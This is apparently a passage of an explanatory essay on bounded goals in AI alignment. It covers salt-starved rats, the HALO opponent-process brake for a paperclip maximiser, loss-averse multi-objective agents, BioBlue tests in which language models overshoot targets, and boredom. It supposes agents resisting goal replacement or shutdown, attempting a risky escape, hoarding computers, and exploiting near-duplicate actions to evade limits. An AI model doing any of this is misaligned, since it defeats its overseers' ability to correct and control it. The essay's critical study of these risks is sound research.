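Other commenters replied that the rat's goal never changed. "Seek salt when short of salt" is a single goal, and the salt level in the rat's blood is part of its situation, as in the enlarged-state argument. A planner with this goal could pass the test at once, because it has learned that the stick brings salt and salt is now rewarding. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* supports this reply. Its model is a traditional reinforcement learner with an added drive that tracks how far the body is from balance, which was enough to model how the taste of salt and the need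 for it combine.

The experiment may not generalise far either. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, researchers recorded rats' dopamine neurons. The taste of salt normally pushed the neurons' activity below its resting level, but in salt-depleted rats it produced larger peaks than sugar did. The researchers know of no other food that switches between punishment and reward. Byrnes contrasts this with rats that had to learn from experience that sugar water relieves thirst. Evolution may have wired in a special response to salt, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about learners in general.

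Even if the instant switch were common, it would be weak evidence for safety. A rat can't refuse to become salt-hungry, because the rule that triggers the hunger is built into it. An AI that knew its developers were about to replace its goal would be more like a person offered a pill that will make them love what they now hate. Millidge grants that many people would probably remove their own loops if they could, to enjoy pleasures without building up tolerance. The animal evidence shows that a learner can act coherently while its needs change, but not whether a capable agent would let someone else change its goals.

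Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a further objection in a comment on *Inner alignment in salt starved rats*. The essay counts the rats as a success for evolution, which "tried" to give them a goal and succeeded. Yudkowsky answered that evolution selected for reproductive fitness, which rats have no concept of. They ended up with a craving for salt and many other drives that happened to help. A developer who trained an AI the same way might likewise get a collection of useful drives without the goal they serve.

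### Opponent processes for a paperclip maker

Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, propose using Solomon and Corbit's theory to limit how often an AI agent repeats an action. Hormesis is the pattern in which a small dose helps and a large one harms. In their scheme, HALO, every repeatable action has a short, strong a-process (the direct good effect) and a longer, weaker b-process (the reaction against it). If the agent seldom acts, each b-process fades before the next one starts. If it acts often, the b-processes accumulate and the total benefit becomes negative.

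The test case is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because nobody told it when to stop. Henry and colleagues simulated the value of paperclips to an office of ten people. In one scenario, the office needs a steady supply. The benefit is greatest at 0.015 clips a minute, or about one an hour, and falls to zero at about 0.025. In the other, the office needs an occasional batch, ideally of 5 clips, and about 12 is too many.

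These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers first decided how many clips the office needed and then adjusted one parameter, the strength of the b-process, until the curve peaked at that number. The simulation shows that opponent processes can represent a limit people already know, but not that they can find one. It also contains no learning agent that might try to get around the limit.

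For other actions, people would start a database by scoring a set of behaviours by hand. The AI would then score each new action by its similarity to those in the database, and ask a human if it found nothing similar. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that this could go wrong for very unfamiliar behaviours and for nearly identical ones that differ only in context. The second problem looks worse for a brake. If the database treats steel clips, brass clips and slightly longer clips as separate behaviours, each gets its own limit of 5. An agent that could think of 1,000 variants could then make 5,000 clips in a batch without exceeding any limit. A coarser measure of similarity would prevent this, but it might also stop a nurse's assistant from fetching medicine for a sixth patient.

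Some parameter choices give no upper limit, so someone would have to rule them out. A short simulation also makes every action look better than it is, because the bad effects arrive later than the good ones.

Opponent processes can also drive repetition, as they do in addiction, where another dose brings immediate relief and the harm comes later. A paperclip agent with the same two processes would stop if it counted the whole aftereffect, but a short-sighted one would keep making clips for the immediate relief. Henry and colleagues recognize this risk and say that designers must make the agent put long-term welfare first. That requirement would itself provide much of the safety, because an agent that reliably put long-term human welfare first would have little need for a simulated opponent process.

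### Counting harm more than benefit

An older proposal borrows loss aversion instead. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, considered agents with several objectives, such as finishing a job and not breaking things. Their best-performing method transforms the agent's forecast $x$ for each objective and then adds up the results:

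$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a fast plan scores +10 on the job and −3 on safety, and a slow plan scores +3 on the job and 0 on safety. If the agent simply adds the scores, it chooses the fast plan, 7 to 3. With the formula, the fast plan scores 2.4 − 19.1 = −16.7 and the slow plan scores 1.4, so the agent chooses the slow plan.

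In the main test, an agent carried bottles along a corridor and had to deliver two. It could carry both at once, but then it had a 10% chance of dropping one on each square, and a dropped bottle broke. The researchers averaged the agents' scores over 5,000 practice rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times. The loss-averse agent scored 6.54, compared with 1.81 for the best earlier method, which gave safety priority up to a set threshold, and 1.48 for a plain sum. Once the agents had finished learning, the best new method and the threshold method differed very little, so the gain came during practice. Their safety scores were about equal. Smith and colleagues attributed the gain to their agent working on both objectives throughout, while the threshold method was slow and uneven in learning to deliver the bottles.

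The loss-averse agent did not do well on every task. In Sokoban, a puzzle where pushing a box into a corner can't be undone, it scored −10.29, while the threshold method scored 10.76. The result also depended on the units. When the researchers multiplied the safety signal in the bottle task by 100, the plain sum scored 6.05 and the loss-averse agent −3.49, so a designer could have got most of the benefit by giving safety more weight. Smith and colleagues' follow-up suggests that the curve worked because it was smooth, since performance fell when they cut it into coarse steps. The tasks were tiny gridworlds, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

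They also foresaw a problem they call decision paralysis. With dozens of objectives, almost any action harms at least one of them, while doing nothing always scores zero. They suggest that the agent ask a human whenever the loss-averse score rules out the action with the highest plain sum and no other usable plan is left.

### What an agent might count as a loss

The formula differs from human loss aversion in ways that matter for safety. It has no kink at zero, so small losses weigh about as much as small gains, and it gets steeper as losses grow. In prospect theory the curve flattens instead, which is why people gamble to avoid a certain loss. Smith and colleagues also set zero at the result of taking no action, whereas people usually measure gains and losses from what they have.

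An AI with humanlike reference-dependent reward could come to value its resources the way the woman in the earlier example valued her mug, which she would sell only for more than twice what she would have paid for it. If it valued computers this way, it would take them on readily and be slow to give them back when the job was done.

Loss aversion could give an agent a stronger motive to resist shutdown than a fixed-reward learner has. A fixed-reward learner may resist because it collects no reward while it is off. If an agent's reference point is its present state, being switched off is also a large and certain loss. If it also shared the human preference for gambling over accepting a certain loss, it might try a risky escape, even one with a slightly worse average outcome than shutdown.

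A designer might reduce the problem by moving the reference point. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people measure gains and losses against what they expected, so an agent that expected to be switched off at six would not count that as a loss. But it would count an extra hour as a gain, and once it came to expect that hour, it would count losing it as a loss.

All of this is inferred from the shape of a curve. Smith and colleagues' agents had no off switch, so their results are not evidence either way.

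### Language models asked to keep a balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, respect a goal with an upper limit. In a simple text task, each model had to keep a number near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step, the model saw its rewards so far and chose how much to add. It earned 1 for each unit it added, but if the number was more than 10 away from the target, it lost 10 for every unit of distance. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps.

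With one number to manage, both models mostly succeeded, and when the number was too high they waited for it to fall. With two independent numbers, they often did well for a while and then let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second number after it had passed its target of 100, and finished 227 above it. In another run it added 15, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount almost without interruption up to 325. By then it was gaining 325 a step for what it added and losing more than 100,000 for being so far above the target.

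A different task had diminishing returns, the most direct brake on pursuing a single goal. The model divided ten units a step between two totals, and each unit earned less as the total it was added to grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards. At the last step, those ten units earned about 0.9, but would have earned about 6.3 if added to the neglected total. The model was also losing 460 a step because of the imbalance. A hint in the prompt about the need for balance helped, but didn't prevent every failure.

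Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of failures but no overall rates, so it's unclear how common these failures were. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and newer ones may not fail this way.

The cause is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that the models may fall back on maximising, or may copy the pattern of their own earlier answers. A series that goes up by 5 each time looks more like copying. Copying also fits the slot-machine experiments, where the layout of the prompt changed what the models chose. The task didn't require the history of earlier steps, so running it again without that history would help separate the two explanations.

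The experiment shows that describing a limited goal to a model, and showing it the penalties, may not be enough to make it stop. It doesn't test what would happen if developers trained a model on rewards that fade, because the rewards were numbers in a prompt and the models' weights never changed.

### A mind that never gets bored

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities that the value of the future most depends on. He argues that an agent with a fixed goal and no boredom would find the best thing it could do and then do it over and over.

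Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent agent can need to explore without tiring of old things. People want a steady supply of new experiences for their own sake, but an ideal maximiser explores only as long as that is likely to increase its total reward. Suppose the best experience it knows is worth 10 a day, and a day of searching is worth nothing in itself but has a 1% chance of finding an experience worth 11. With 10,000 days left, a day of searching gains 100 on average and gives up 10, so the agent searches. With fewer than 1,000 days left, it stops and repeats the best experience it has found until the end. If it has an endless future but a discount factor of 0.99, it never searches, because an extra 1 a day for ever is worth only about 100 to it, and a 1% chance of that is worth about 1.

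The inference from a fixed goal to repetitive behavior is sound for goals that score each moment separately, but it is reasoning about ideal agents, and no experiment on AI systems supports it. A recent version appears in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an AI that wanted tiny titanium cubes wouldn't tire of making them, and that if it did feel something like boredom, it would probably be bored by different things than humans are.

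A designer can still write variety into a fixed goal. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested valuing a whole history, such as eating strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, instead of each act of eating strawberries. For example, an agent's score could be the sum of the square roots of the number of days spent on each kind of experience. Then 10,000 days of one experience would score 100, and 100 days on each of 100 experiences would score 1,000. Even if the favourite counted five times as much as the others, spending all 10,000 days on it would score only 500. An agent with this goal would seek variety without its reward adapting, because the score for a given history never changes.

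Even so, much of Yudkowsky's point still holds, since someone has to put the variety in and decide what counts as different. He says that people shouldn't get bored with breathing or with learning from evidence, but that a video game with slightly different colours is still the same game. A mind that counted the recoloured game as new could spend for ever on what people would call one experience. HALO, with its thousand kinds of paperclip, has the same weakness.

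People disagree about it as well. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since many people happily keep winning the same way year after year. In his view, they want a new car or a promotion for the status it brings. Another reader pointed to players who have enjoyed thousands of rounds of *Mario Kart*.

An AI system that serves people may not need to feel boredom itself to protect their capacity for it. A commenter on *Against against boredom* argues, about human lives in general, that nobody has to remove boredom from people if the world has enough interesting things in it. A librarian can see that a reader is tired of detective stories without being tired of them herself, and an AI could learn the same from what people say and choose. It would have to learn what they find repetitive, which is harder than counting different items.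 For example, the simulated recommender scored well on variety even though it led its users' tastes round in circles.
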